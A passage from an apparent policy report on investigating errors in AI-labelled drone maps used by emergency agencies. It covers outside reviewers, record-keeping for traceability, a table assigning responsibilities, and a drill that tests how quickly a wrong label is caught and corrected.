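Aviation offers a compromise. Pilots and others can send confidential safety reports to a system run by NASA, and the FAA does not use those reports to punish them unless they involve accidents or crimes. An emergency agency could likewise protect a data manager who reports a near miss, while keeping maps, logs and dispatch records available to the family of someone who dies.

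### What an outside investigator adds

An agency that reviews its own error has reasons to end the inquiry at the data manager, because looking further may implicate the director who bought the software. The NTSB has no stake in protecting an airline or a police drone programme. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes it as an independent federal agency with a duty to establish the facts and probable cause of civil aviation accidents.

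The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of the 2025 midair collision near Washington went well beyond the two crews. The recommendations in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* cover helicopter routes, air traffic control procedures, safety management, data sharing and collision-avoidance technology. The board also published a docket of supporting material, so outsiders can check its reasoning. US law bars the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, which helps separate the search for causes from disputes over compensation.

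Independent investigators may still lack expertise in drones. According to Commercial UAV News, one report on the drone collision at Daytona Beach listed the defining event as a collision with "Object/Terrain". The article's writer thought investigators unfamiliar with drones might draw the wrong conclusions. The board also cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations.

The Harbour Road error would probably fall outside its work, because no aircraft crashed and the ambulance arrived undamaged. A state could name outside reviewers for such errors before the hurricane season, perhaps an emergency manager from another state and a machine-learning specialist who had no part in the product. The agreement should let them obtain the records without permission from the people under review.

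### Records that make an error traceable

The reviewers need to tell apart several causes that would produce the same detour. The model may have misread a shadow, or the road line may have been in the wrong place. The data manager may have corrected the label, only for the dispatcher to open an older copy. To separate these, the agency should keep:

- the original pictures and flight log, with the time, height and camera angle
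- the stitched map and the exact road and building files used with it
- the version of the model, its settings and the label it first produced
- the name of the reviewer, the time spent, and each label before and after the check
- the version released, any warning on it, and everyone who opened or downloaded it
- the dispatcher's decision, the reason for it, and what the crew found on the ground.

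All devices need synchronized clocks, or reviewers may put events in the wrong order. Every map should also show its version number and expiry time in the image itself, because people will send screenshots by phone, and the data store cannot record that.

A log can prove that the dispatcher opened version two at 16:05, but not that the dispatcher noticed the red line or believed it. A one-sentence reason in the dispatch record would help, but staff will not write one for every journey during a hurricane. The agency could require it only when an AI label changes an ambulance's route.

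Six months may be too short a time to keep the records. The family may not learn about the map until a review is published, and lawsuits often begin even later. The agency should stop all deletion as soon as anyone reports a death, an injury or a serious near miss, and should store a copy of the records where the people involved cannot edit it.

When a crew reports that Harbour Road is open, staff can also use the access list to send an immediate correction to everyone who opened the wrong map, then phone those who do not reply. The data manager at CURSE would have had no direct way to do this.

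### A responsibility table to agree before deployment

The following table assigns each task in handling the information to one person and lists what that person needs from the agency. Authority to send and command the drone belongs in the separate chart described earlier.

| Responsibility | Who answers for it | What that person needs | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking usable pictures | Drone pilot | Instructions on height, overlap and lighting | Flight log, original pictures |
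| Disclosing the model's known faults | Developer's named contact | Error reports from the field | Version notes, list of unsuitable uses |
| Approving the model for a particular use | Agency director | Test results for that use | Signed approval with limits |
| Checking and releasing the map | Data manager | Enough time, the full pictures and the power to withhold the map | Labels before and after the check |
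| Controlling access and sending corrections | Planning section chief | A list of users that updates itself | Access log, replies to corrections |
| Setting the rule for unchecked labels | Incident commander | A realistic estimate of checking time | Written order |
| Acting on a label | Dispatcher or field supervisor | A visible warning and a number to call | Decision and reason |
| Handling claims and compensation | Agency's legal officer | The contract, insurance and state immunity rules | Signed terms |
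| Investigating an error | Named outside reviewer | Direct access to every record | Published findings |

Each person named in the table should sign their row, and may refuse if the third column is empty. A data manager who has no power to withhold a map should not sign for its release. If the agency cannot fill a row, it should not use the system for that purpose until it can.

The agencies can test the table at their next exercise. After the data manager releases a map, the organisers put one wrong road label on it without telling anyone. They then time how long it takes for someone to notice the error, and how long it takes for the correction to reach everyone who opened the map.
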